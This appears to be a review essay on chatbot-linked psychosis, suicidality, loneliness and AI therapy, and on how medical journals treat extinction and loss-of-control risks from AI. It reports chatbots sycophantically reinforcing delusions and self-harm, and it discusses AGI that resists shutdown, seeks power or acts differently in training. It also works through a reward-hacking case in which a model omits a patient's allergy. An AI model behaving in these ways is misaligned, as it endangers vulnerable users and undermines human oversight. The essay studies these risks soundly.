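Case reports are useful because a psychiatrist can take a full history and sometimes read the conversation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. The report includes excerpts from his conversations, which are better evidence of reinforcement than a relative's memory would be. But drugs had already brought on the episode, so the case cannot show that he would have stayed well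 without the chatbot.

Two groups have searched hospital records, where the total number of patients is known. Østergaard and colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Futurism reported that they found 181 notes with such mentions. In 38 patients, or about 0.07%, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Mentions rose over time, partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots. Østergaard thinks there are many more cases than these 38, which is plausible because clinicians who do not ask about chatbots will not write about them.

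*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care since December 2022, the researchers found 73 with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes, and sorted them into three groups.

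| How AI appeared in the notes | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI in a delusion, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Bergson and colleagues classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst in three. The remaining patient fitted no category. All but three of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. The typical patient in this group was therefore someone with a history of mental illness whose symptoms the chatbot seemed to make worse.

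Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be particularly vulnerable. The table fits that explanation, but clinicians may also look harder for a trigger when a patient becomes psychotic for the first time, and so be more likely to ask about ChatGPT and blame it. Twenty-four of the 28 interactions appeared in the notes after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was known to be sycophantic, but the number of people using chatbots also rose greatly over the same period.

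Bergson and colleagues are less convincing when they say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues counted patients whom a chatbot had apparently harmed over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in one week, whatever the cause. With 700 million users, 0.07% would be about 490,000 people a week. This shows that very many people with possible psychosis or mania use ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT makes them better or worse.

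Surveys have the same difficulty. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a screening questionnaire to identify those at higher risk of psychosis. The higher-risk group was no more likely than the rest to have tried generative AI. Among those who had tried it, 22% of the higher-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest, and the higher-risk group had about three times the odds of regarding it as a therapist. Between 13% and 31% of higher-risk users, depending on the question, agreed that they had had some delusion-like experience involving AI. This result partly reflects how the group was selected, because the screening questionnaire also includes questions about unusual beliefs. Participants were surveyed only once, so the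 study cannot show whether psychosis risk led to AI use or the reverse.

According to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, Shen and colleagues reported in *JAMA Psychiatry* that every version of ChatGPT they tested often replied inappropriately to psychotic statements, though newer versions did somewhat better. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely than GPT-4o to challenge delusional premises. For *DelusionEval* (2026), researchers gave current models 677 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, and recorded how the models continued them. The models still showed behaviour characteristic of the spirals. This is a severe test because each conversation had already gone wrong. It shows that the models may fail to help a user out of a spiral, but not that they would have started it.

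The evidence that chatbots amplify psychosis is therefore much better than the evidence that they cause it in healthy people, although a few reported cases involve people with no known history of mental illness. Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can trigger delusions in people prone to them, but calls his opinion uninteresting until someone tests it. A better study would follow people from before they began using a chatbot heavily, with access to their conversations. Researchers could also run experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with users, although no ethics committee should let them give the most agreeable version to people who are already delusional.

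Amplifying a delusion is still a serious harm. A patient who might otherwise have accepted treatment may refuse it for months because a chatbot's replies keep reinforcing the belief that the doctors are part of a plot.

### When a user is suicidal

In the Danish records, suicidal thoughts were among the most common harms, but such records seldom show the chatbot's replies. Those replies matter because a suicidal person may tell a chatbot something they have told nobody else. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a 2026 commentary by Keshavan and colleagues, who warned that chatbots may fail to recognise suicidality. They supported generative AI for people with serious mental illness only as an addition to care, under a clinician's supervision.

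Explicit statements are the easiest to test and probably the easiest to fix. If a user writes "I want to kill myself", a developer can check whether the reply expresses concern and gives a hotline number. Even then the results can be erratic, as they were for the crisis messages in the *Nature Medicine* test of ChatGPT Health. Hints are harder to deal with. In an experiment by Yeung and colleagues, described in the scoping review, chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the simulated user only implied. People often hint at suicide too, and a possible hint, such as a request for help with a will, has many innocent explanations.

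A more sensitive detector would catch more hints of suicidal intent but also raise more false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve suicidal intent, and that a detector catches 90 of these but also flags 1% of the others. It would flag 1,089 conversations, of which only about 8% would involve suicidal intent. That would be acceptable if the only response to a flag were a gentle question and a phone number, but it would be a poor basis for calling the police.

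A chatbot can also make a suicidal person worse by agreeing that things are hopeless, even if it doesn't miss any signal. OpenAI was already testing its models' answers on suicide when it released the April 2025 update, which it later found to be "reinforcing negative emotions". A test of single answers could easily overlook this, because each sympathetic reply may look appropriate and the danger may come only after many of them. Kumari and Otermans want chatbots to direct users in danger to crisis services, but warn against relying on automatic detection alone.

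### Companions and loneliness

Many more people use chatbots for company than become delusional. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI for company still had human friends.

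In an online survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness led to the AI use, the AI use affected their social lives, or something else explains both. The survey relied on self-reports, and the word "companion" may cover anything from an occasional chat to a nightly romance. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common.

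Some psychiatrists see the more extreme attachments as a kind of addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, like gambling, that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. This would focus attention on loss of control, which matters more than hours of use. A widower who talks to a chatbot for an hour each evening does not obviously have a disorder if he still sees his daughter on Sundays, but he may if he cancels her visits to keep talking.

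An experiment published in November 2026 gives better evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Few of them used AI mainly for company, and 84% used it most often for productivity. Those who stopped for fourteen days became less lonely than the others, spent more time socialising and met more people face to face. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

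The difference in loneliness was modest (p = 0.03), and participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see people. The difference persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI, which suggests that some had kept up their new habits. If the result holds, AI products that don't act as a friend could also make people lonelier, and safeguards aimed at companion chatbots would not address this. For example, someone who asks AI how to fix a spreadsheet has one less reason to talk to a colleague.

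### Chatbots as treatment

Writers weigh these harms against the large number of people who need psychological help and cannot get it. Buck and Maheux cite evidence that people offered treatments using generative AI have improved more than people on a waiting list. In a trial of this kind, researchers randomly assign some people to use the chatbot at once and others to wait, then compare their symptoms. Random assignment makes it possible to show that being offered the chatbot helped, which no survey of ordinary users could do.

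However, a waiting list is a lenient comparison, because people on it know they are getting no treatment, while those using the chatbot get attention and have reason to expect improvement. A chatbot could do better than a waiting list and still be worse than a human therapist, or no better than a good self-help book. Østergaard was "not impressed" by the trials so far and wants chatbots to face the same standards as other treatments. Some jurisdictions have restricted AI therapy by law.

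Such trials also provide little evidence about ChatGPT, because a chatbot designed for therapy can have a narrower purpose and stricter safeguards than a general assistant. Specialized chatbots can still be unsafe. In 2023, Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people seeking help, gave some of them weight-loss advice.

Chatbots may help some people and harm others. The Danish researchers also found patients who used chatbots constructively, to understand their symptoms or to feel less alone. If a chatbot eased mild depression in thousands of people and worsened psychosis in a few, the average result would still be an improvement, and a trial of a few hundred people would probably include none of those harmed. Doctors handle similar trade-offs with medicines by screening patients and watching for side effects, but someone using a general chatbot at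 home gets neither screening nor monitoring.

### Who should prevent it

In a 2023 editorial, Østergaard asked clinicians to be alert. In 2025 he also wanted psychiatric services to advise vulnerable patients to be very careful with chatbots, and governments to require "psychological safety tests" before companies could release chatbots. Kumari and Otermans hold developers, clinicians, policymakers and users responsible, but consider developers more responsible because they control the design.

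Writers disagree most about how much to ask of users. *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, a letter to a psychiatric journal, criticised a case report that had suggested preventing delusions by teaching people more about AI. The letter pointed out that companies optimise chatbots for engagement, which tends to make the chatbots flatter users. This objection is strong for psychosis, because patients often lose the ability to doubt their beliefs just when they need it. Teaching may still help patients' relatives notice what is happening, as well as people who are lonely but not psychotic.

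On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits against OpenAI under state consumer protection laws. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about these risks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the chatbot of coaching people to commit suicide while "pretending to be their fake friend".

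The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values, a demand that comes from the field of AI safety rather than psychiatry. Because the suits rest partly on what OpenAI told consumers, the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular person's illness, which would be difficult given the medical evidence.

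OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It said that no system could be perfect and that it would keep working with experts and the states. The reply focused on young users, but the 28 patients at Vanderbilt had a median age of 27.5, and the youngest was 17.

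## Extinction, loss of control and the distance from AI safety research

Some of the states suing OpenAI want to limit its work on self-improving AI. In May 2023, a group of doctors and public health experts called in *BMJ Global Health* for a moratorium on all development of such AI, which they thought might threaten human existence. Few other articles in health journals have adopted the largest concerns of AI safety research, and some contributors think that dwelling on extinction does harm.

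### The case for a moratorium

Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, began with more familiar threats to public health and ended with extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can analyse personal data on a huge scale, which helps governments and companies to manipulate and control people.
2. AI makes it cheap to build weapons that choose and kill people without human supervision.
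3. AI will put many people out of work, and unemployment damages health.
4. Self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could learn the full range of human tasks, might harm or subjugate humans.
5. Adequate regulation does not yet exist, and the time left to create it is short.
6. Therefore governments should prohibit some kinds of AI and halt the development of self-improving AGI.

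BMJ Group's press release, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, gives the experts' main examples. For manipulation, they cite elections in Kenya, the United States and France between 2013 and 2017. They also say that at least 75 countries besides China are expanding AI surveillance. For weapons, they describe small armed drones that could be mass-produced and could kill "at an industrial scale". They cite estimates that AI will eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs within about a decade.

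These three premises concern technology that exists or nearly exists, but the evidence for them is uneven. A list of elections does not show that AI changed any result. Unemployed people have worse health on average, but this is partly because some people lose their jobs when they become ill. Federspiel and colleagues also admit that nobody knows how people would respond if work became unnecessary for everyone. One of their examples of biased AI, quoted by Common Dreams, is a pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood) that gave falsely high readings for patients with darker skin. Oximeters without AI have the same fault, which comes from the way light passes through skin.

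The premise about AGI is more speculative. Federspiel and colleagues say that the potential for very intelligent machines to harm people "is real and has to be considered", and that connecting them to vehicles, robots and weapons would increase the danger. This does not explain why such a machine would do harm. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of extinction risks, gives the usual explanation from AI safety research. A highly capable system with the wrong goals might treat human oversight as an obstacle, and might change the environment in ways that kill people because its goals give human survival no weight.

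Federspiel and colleagues justify a moratorium by the precautionary principle, which holds that people should guard against a grave danger before they have proof of it. The moratorium covers only self-improving AGI and would still allow a program that searches for antibiotics. This weakens critics' common objection that delay is dangerous too, because AI may find new drugs. Enforcing this limit is the harder problem, since the same research on coding or reasoning might improve a drug-discovery tool and help an AI system improve itself.

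Much of the public heard a broader demand. BMJ Group's headline referred to a halt to all AI research and development. According to Advisory Board's *Is AI an 'existential threat to humanity'?* (2023), David McCoy, one of the five authors, told reporters that a moratorium was needed until there were adequate safeguards, and that it was "far from clear" that AI's benefits in medicine outweighed its harms. A hospital manager who read only the news might have thought the group wanted to stop trials of software that reads X-rays.

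The article is also weaker evidence of how doctors reacted to ChatGPT than its date suggests. Its manuscript number, bmjgh-2022-010435, indicates that the journal received it in 2022, so Federspiel and colleagues probably wrote the first version before ChatGPT's release or in the month after it. This would explain why their main examples are facial recognition, drones and targeted political messages. They also echo calls for a moratorium. If these include the best-known one, an open letter of March 2023 that asked companies to pause training the most powerful models for six months, they must have revised the article later. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) presented the article alongside the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google, which made it look like part of that spring's alarm about AI.

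### Warnings in 2024 and 2025

Faerron Guzmán, who proposed the global AI treaty, wrote that misaligned AI could disrupt the supply chains, utilities and economic systems on which health depends, or the systems that control nuclear weapons. Public health workers would recognise this path to catastrophe. If the software that runs a country's medicine distribution fails, whatever the cause, people with diabetes run out of insulin.

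Early in 2023 a colleague told Faerron Guzmán not to worry, because a language model only predicts the next word in a sentence. That describes pre-training accurately but is a poor guide to what a model can do. To predict the next word of a correct diagnosis, a model has to do at least some of the work of diagnosing. By late 2026 leading models were also carrying out software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, writing most of the code at the companies that build them, and doing a growing share of those companies' research.

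*Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) gives the fullest account in a medical journal of the concerns of AI safety research. Armitage, a general practitioner and academic in Nottingham, complains that "very little has been written" about AGI in the medical literature. The early reviews support this, since even the rarest concerns Sallam listed do not include extinction. But Armitage does not report a systematic search, and an earlier version of the essay, *Artificial general intelligence*, published on a general practice website in May 2025, cites neither Federspiel and colleagues nor Faerron Guzmán.

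Armitage divides the threats into misuse and misalignment. In misuse, people use AGI to do harm, for instance by altering patients' records, spreading false information about vaccines or designing a new pathogen. In misalignment, the system pursues a goal in a way nobody wanted. An AGI told to reduce deaths in childbirth might sterilise women by force, and one told to control infectious disease might quarantine everyone. Humans might also lose control of a system that seeks power, resists being shut down, or behaves well in training but differently in use.

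AI safety researchers would accept that a machine clever enough to sterilise a population, as in the sterilisation example, would also understand that nobody had meant that. They would still consider it dangerous, because a machine can understand what people want without having the goal of doing it, just as a fraudster can understand a victim's wishes. Armitage's imagined cases cannot show whether training gives a model the intended goal or only an accurate picture of it, which is an empirical question.

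Armitage sometimes claims more than the argument supports. The May version says that a superintelligent machine would "almost certainly" disable its own off switch, a claim the medical journal version omits. The journal article also calls the language models of 2025 "narrow" AI, with little or no autonomy and no ability to transfer knowledge between domains. This description was already doubtful when the article appeared, and it is wrong about current models, which can write a program, summarise a trial and plan the steps of a long task. The error makes the warning seem to be about a more distant technology than it is.

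### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Armitage and Federspiel's group both draw on the history of doctors who campaigned against nuclear war. Federspiel's group included Ruth Mitchell, who chaired the board of the best-known organisation of such doctors, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and Carlos Umaña, who was its co-president. American and Soviet doctors founded the organisation in 1980, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 for teaching the public what nuclear war would do to health. Armitage proposes a coalition of health professionals that would study and publicise the health effects of AI with the same rigour.

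The comparison with nuclear weapons is sound in several ways. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus would cross borders as fallout does, and doctors could do little for most victims of either. Rival governments have reasons to keep building both technologies. Doctors in rival countries can sometimes talk when their governments will not, and many people trust doctors more than they trust companies or politicians.

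However, the doctors who warned about nuclear war in the 1980s had stronger evidence. They could describe the burns and radiation sickness of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and count the hospital beds in Boston or Moscow to show that no health service could cope. Few people doubted that a warhead would explode, whereas experts disagree about whether AGI is dangerous. Medical training gives no special insight into whether a machine will resist being shut down, so doctors have less authority on AGI than they had on nuclear war. The risks of AI are also harder to publicise because, as Armitage admits, they are less "immediately visceral" than a nuclear explosion.

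A medical campaign against some kinds of AI would also have to distinguish them from the tools its own members use every day. Doctors who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons did not have this problem, because the weapons had no use in medicine. The control of dangerous pathogens may be a closer precedent, since laboratories need the pathogens for research even though they could cause an epidemic.

The nuclear campaign's record is mixed. *Reducing the risks of nuclear war*, a joint editorial published by medical journals in 2023, stated that doctors led by IPPNW had "helped to end the cold war arms race" (quoted in Progressive Hub's *The nuclear-armed states must eliminate their nuclear arsenals before they eliminate us*). This may be true, but the claim comes from the campaign's supporters, and many other things changed in the 1980s. The editorial also describes how IPPNW launched a wider campaign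 in 2007 that led to a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017. The treaty had 68 member states by 2023, but no country that owns nuclear weapons has backed it. An AI treaty would have the same defect if the United States and China did not join.

IPPNW has since concentrated on the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems, where its expertise is clearer. Its *Nuclear Weapons and AI* argues that people have avoided nuclear war several times because someone disregarded a false alarm or a protocol, and that automation could remove this safeguard. In July 2026 IPPNW helped to convene an assembly of Nobel laureates at the Pope's summer residence. More than 200 laureates, scientists, diplomats and others attended, according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reported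 that they asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the command of nuclear weapons. This demand does not depend on AGI, since an ordinary program that misreads a radar signal could start a war.

A declaration on AI and nuclear weapons published by The Elders, a group of former political leaders, goes further. It says that no organisation should begin fully automated self-improvement of an AI system unless it can monitor the process and, if necessary, stop it. This condition is milder than the moratorium of 2023 and easier to defend to people who doubt that AGI is dangerous, because almost anyone would see a problem with a company running an experiment it cannot monitor or stop.

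### Whether extinction distracts from present harm

Many writers on health ethics thought that such warnings made matters worse. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, makes this argument more fully than any other paper in a health journal. Its title alludes to a fable in which an animal mistakes a falling fruit for the end of the world and starts a stampede. It argues that extinction makes such good headlines that it distracts from harms AI already causes, including bias, false information and loss of privacy. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a shorter blog post by Jecker and colleagues, asks why anyone would worry about a biased algorithm when "we face a robot apocalypse".

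They also distrust the people who give these warnings. Some warnings come from technology companies, which profit from AI and would like to shape the rules for it. Jecker and colleagues associate many others with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and object that it can justify neglecting poor people who are alive now. They add that people who never come to exist because of an extinction have not been wronged.

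The objection to longtermism doesn't address much of the case for preventing extinction. Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, including the poor patients whom Jecker and colleagues want to protect, so even someone who gives no weight to future generations has reason to prevent it. If the chance of extinction were one in 10,000, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 800,000. If the chance were one in ten billion, it would be less than one. The dispute therefore depends largely on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure.

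Some academic scientists with no AI product to sell have given the same warning as the companies, so the companies' conflict of interest is a poor reason to reject it, though it is a good reason to reject their proposals for regulating themselves.

Jecker and colleagues are more convincing when they compare AI with other threats. They think it inconsistent to halt AI because it might cause extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. They assume without argument that these threats are at least as likely as AI to destroy humanity, but the demand for consistency is reasonable. They also point out that AI has already helped researchers discover two antibiotics, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023. They still ask readers to take the risk of extinction seriously "alongside other urgent ethics concerns".

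The dispute extended to the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held in November 2023. Two weeks beforehand, Davis objected in *UK AI Safety Summit will Impact Global Health* (*Health and Human Rights Journal*) that OpenAI had helped to frame the agenda around extreme risks while asking for light regulation and certification by the companies themselves. Davis asked whose security the summit would protect, since women, minorities and people in poorer countries suffer most from existing AI and had little voice there.

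Davis's best argument comes from health policy. Before COVID-19, countries assessed their own readiness for a pandemic, and the United States and Britain rated themselves highly but then did very badly. Davis concluded that checking AI companies' safety claims requires independent review, protection for whistle-blowers and a say for affected communities. These measures would also help reveal whether a company had ignored signs that a model could help make a weapon, so people worried about extinction have as much reason to want them as Davis does.

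Burki (2024) reported on the summit afterwards in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Crossing the frontier* described how about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society had met to focus on the most advanced AI. Burki considered what AI meant for British health care, including medical devices, and who would regulate it and be accountable for it. Readers of a medical journal need to know this, but the government had called the meeting to discuss a different subject.

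By the time of the Paris summit in 2025, the British government had become less willing to sign international commitments. The PHG Foundation, a British health policy organisation, worried in *First do no harm* that Britain's refusal to sign the summit's agreement would make it harder to align the regulation of health AI across borders. It also observed that ethical concerns were still present but no longer dominated discussion. This is a difficulty for the distraction argument, because governments that talked less about catastrophe did not obviously talk more about bias.

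The best-known editorial of the time, in the general science journal *Nature*, urged people in June 2023 to stop talking about a future AI "doomsday" because AI already posed risks. Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price is a philosopher who helped to found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk and so has a stake in the subject, but emergency doctors already work by this principle. They admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one person with a heart attack would be much worse.

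Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which is roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. AI safety researchers' estimates deserve less confidence than the *Challenger* engineers' did, because the engineers had worked on the seals and nobody has yet built the machine the researchers fear.

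Price's principle shows that dismissing the risk requires strong evidence. It does not determine how much money a health ministry should move from maternity care to AI safety, because that also depends on whether the money would achieve anything. Price argues that governments should deal with both kinds of risk and that rules made now will constrain later choices.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction displaces other concerns about AI. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently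 reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants rated these harms as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had seen.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that alarming headlines make the public forget present harms. They did not test Davis's concern, which was about the agenda of a two-day summit, where time spent on one subject leaves less for others. Testing that would require looking at budgets, laws and officials' time.

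### How the two literatures differ

Typical warnings in health journals differ from those in AI safety research on the four threat-model questions, though both fields have exceptions.

| | Health journals | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the harm? | A false, biased or flattering answer, and a person who relies on it | Deliberate misuse, or a capable system with unintended goals |
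| Who suffers? | Patients, students, readers of research | Possibly everyone |
| By what path? | A consultation, a medical record, a published article | A weapon, a cyberattack, loss of human control |
| Who should prevent it? | Mostly clinicians, authors and teachers | Mostly developers and governments |
| Usual evidence | Opinion at first, then case reports, surveys and trials | Theoretical argument, expert forecasts, tests of models |
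| Time until harm | Minutes to years | Now to decades |

Health professionals and AI safety researchers differ most sharply over who should act to reduce the risks. Health professions have long experience of regulating their own members and very little of regulating software companies, so they usually began by telling members to check references, verify doses and teach students. AI safety researchers tend to start from the model, which only the company can change. Public health writers are an exception. McCoy told reporters that AI was "a collective policy and systems issue" that clinicians could not handle as individuals, and the researchers who ran the disinformation audits wrote to developers.

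The two fields also use the same words for different things, so a doctor and an AI safety researcher could agree that a hospital needs "safe, aligned AI" and expect quite different work to follow. *Safety challenges of AI in medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists and medical researchers, divides safety into reliability and alignment. Most of its discussion of reliability would be familiar to a hospital statistician. For example, it cites a program for reading retinal images that made errors on 5.5% of the images used to train it and on 46.6% of images from another vendor. Its discussion of alignment covers reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended shortcut to a high score, but also confusing screens and clinicians' distrust.

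Reference lists give a little more evidence of the distance between the two fields. Armitage's website essay cites 22 works, including books by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The only works it cites from the health literature are an earlier piece by Armitage and some older studies of unemployment. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine*, a 2025 study of medical AI publications, opens with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, then moves on to medical uses of AI. Two articles are too few to measure a division between the fields, but they show how a writer can mention the other field's concern without drawing on its research.

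Doctors expect evidence for a treatment, and many would reject one supported by the kind of argument that AI safety researchers use. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy, an important funder of AI safety work, came to prioritise the subject. Its "shallow investigation" consisted of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already warned about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. A medical research council would not normally approve a large programme on this basis.

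The standards differ less than they appear to, because most of the health journals' early warnings also came before the data. Human extinction can't be studied in a randomised trial, but medicine has its own ways of acting before harm occurs. A drug company has to test a new compound on cells and animals, and show the regulator the results, before giving it to people. Federspiel and colleagues apply the same burden of proof to AGI. That burden is harder to meet for AGI because toxicologists know fairly well which tests predict harm to humans, whereas AI safety researchers are still working out which tests predict the behaviour of a more capable model.

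The two literatures differ less in their time horizons than critics such as Jecker and colleagues suggest. Armitage cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers collectively gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the previous year's forecast. A nursing student who is 20 in 2026 will be 41 in 2047, with more than half a career ahead. Harm from lost clinical skill, which nurse educators regard as an ordinary professional concern, could take almost as long to appear. Forecasts that move by thirteen years in one year are not very reliable, but they don't support the idea that the subject is in the distant future.

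### A discharge summary without an allergy

An invented case illustrates the difference in method. Mrs Hale, who is 71, is allergic to penicillin. She spends five days in hospital with a broken hip, and an LLM drafts her discharge summary from the notes. The draft is fluent and accurate but omits the allergy. A tired junior doctor signs it. Two weeks later Mrs Hale goes to an out-of-hours clinic with a chest infection, and a doctor who has only the summary prescribes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin. She has a severe reaction but survives.

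A patient safety investigator would ask why nobody caught the omission. The doctor had 14 summaries to sign before the end of the shift, the template had no compulsory box for allergies, and the pharmacist who normally checked the summaries was on leave. The investigator might recommend that the hospital's software, rather than the model, copy the allergy list from the patient's record. This is cheap and would work whatever caused the omission. It would not help with information the template has no box for, such as a daughter's remark that codeine makes her mother confused.

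An AI safety researcher would be more interested in why the model left the allergy out. The model might have overlooked it in a long file, which would be a failure of ability. Or the developer might have trained the model on doctors' ratings that rewarded the omission. Suppose doctors give a complete but long summary seven points out of ten and a short one eight. When a short summary omits an allergy, they notice only one time in 20, and then give it zero. The short, dangerous summary earns an average of 7.6 points and the complete one earns seven, so training would favour the omission. This is reward hacking, and it can happen without any intent to harm Mrs Hale.

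The researcher would therefore rerun the case with small changes, check whether the model could state the allergy when asked, and look for other omissions that raters tend not to notice. If the cause lay in the ratings, the same fault would appear in every hospital that used the model, and a new template in Mrs Hale's hospital would not protect patients elsewhere. The developer would have to change how it scores summaries, which a junior doctor cannot do.

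Each analysis can go wrong on its own. The researcher might spend months improving the model while the hospital kept giving one doctor 14 summaries to sign. The investigator might close the case as human error and never tell the developer. The copied allergy list matters most for Mrs Hale's next admission, and the hospital could introduce it within weeks. Patients at other hospitals will benefit only if somebody sends the report to the company and the company acts on it.

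The case would change if the LLM were an agent, a system that takes a series of actions with little supervision. It might write the summary, send it to the clinic, order the follow-up prescription and record that someone had checked the allergies. The junior doctor would have no draft to sign, and an investigator could not trust the record without a separate log of the system's actions.

### Shared concerns and neglected ones

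The concerns of medical journals and AI safety research overlap most clearly on overreliance. Doctors call it automation bias and worry that a colleague will accept a wrong dose. McCoy described a more general form, in which professionals surrender "epistemic authority to machines", letting machines decide what counts as knowledge. AI safety researchers worry about the same habit in people who supervise powerful systems, because a supervisor who approves everything provides no control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise groups unreliable output with loss of control. The experiments on clinicians who received flawed advice are therefore useful to both fields.

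Sycophancy is another shared concern. Psychiatrists saw it in patients whose chatbots endorsed their delusions, and AI safety researchers study it as a simple case of training that rewards the wrong thing. Armitage connects the two with a hypothetical model that praises a patient's plan to stop antipsychotic medication. Psychiatrists can contribute knowledge of how a belief changes over weeks, which tests of single answers don't measure.

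Both fields are also concerned about biological misuse, although few health articles examined it in detail. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes in a short section that AI has already produced designs for lethal drugs and that a malicious person might use AI to create a biological weapon. The review considers it less plausible, but possible, that a machine will become self-aware and more intelligent than humans. Self-awareness is a distraction here, because a system does not need it to help someone make a pathogen or to pursue a harmful goal of its own.

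*Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats*, a 2024 article on catastrophic risks to public health, starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk, which it gives as 16.67%. Ord's figure was one in six, his personal judgement of the risk from all causes over the next hundred years. The two decimal places make it look like a measurement. Public health specialists could contribute more by estimating things they know about, such as how quickly a laboratory network would detect a new virus, or which step in making one is hardest for an amateur. A language model adds little danger by explaining a published method that is easy to find, but much more by helping with the practical problems that usually stop people.

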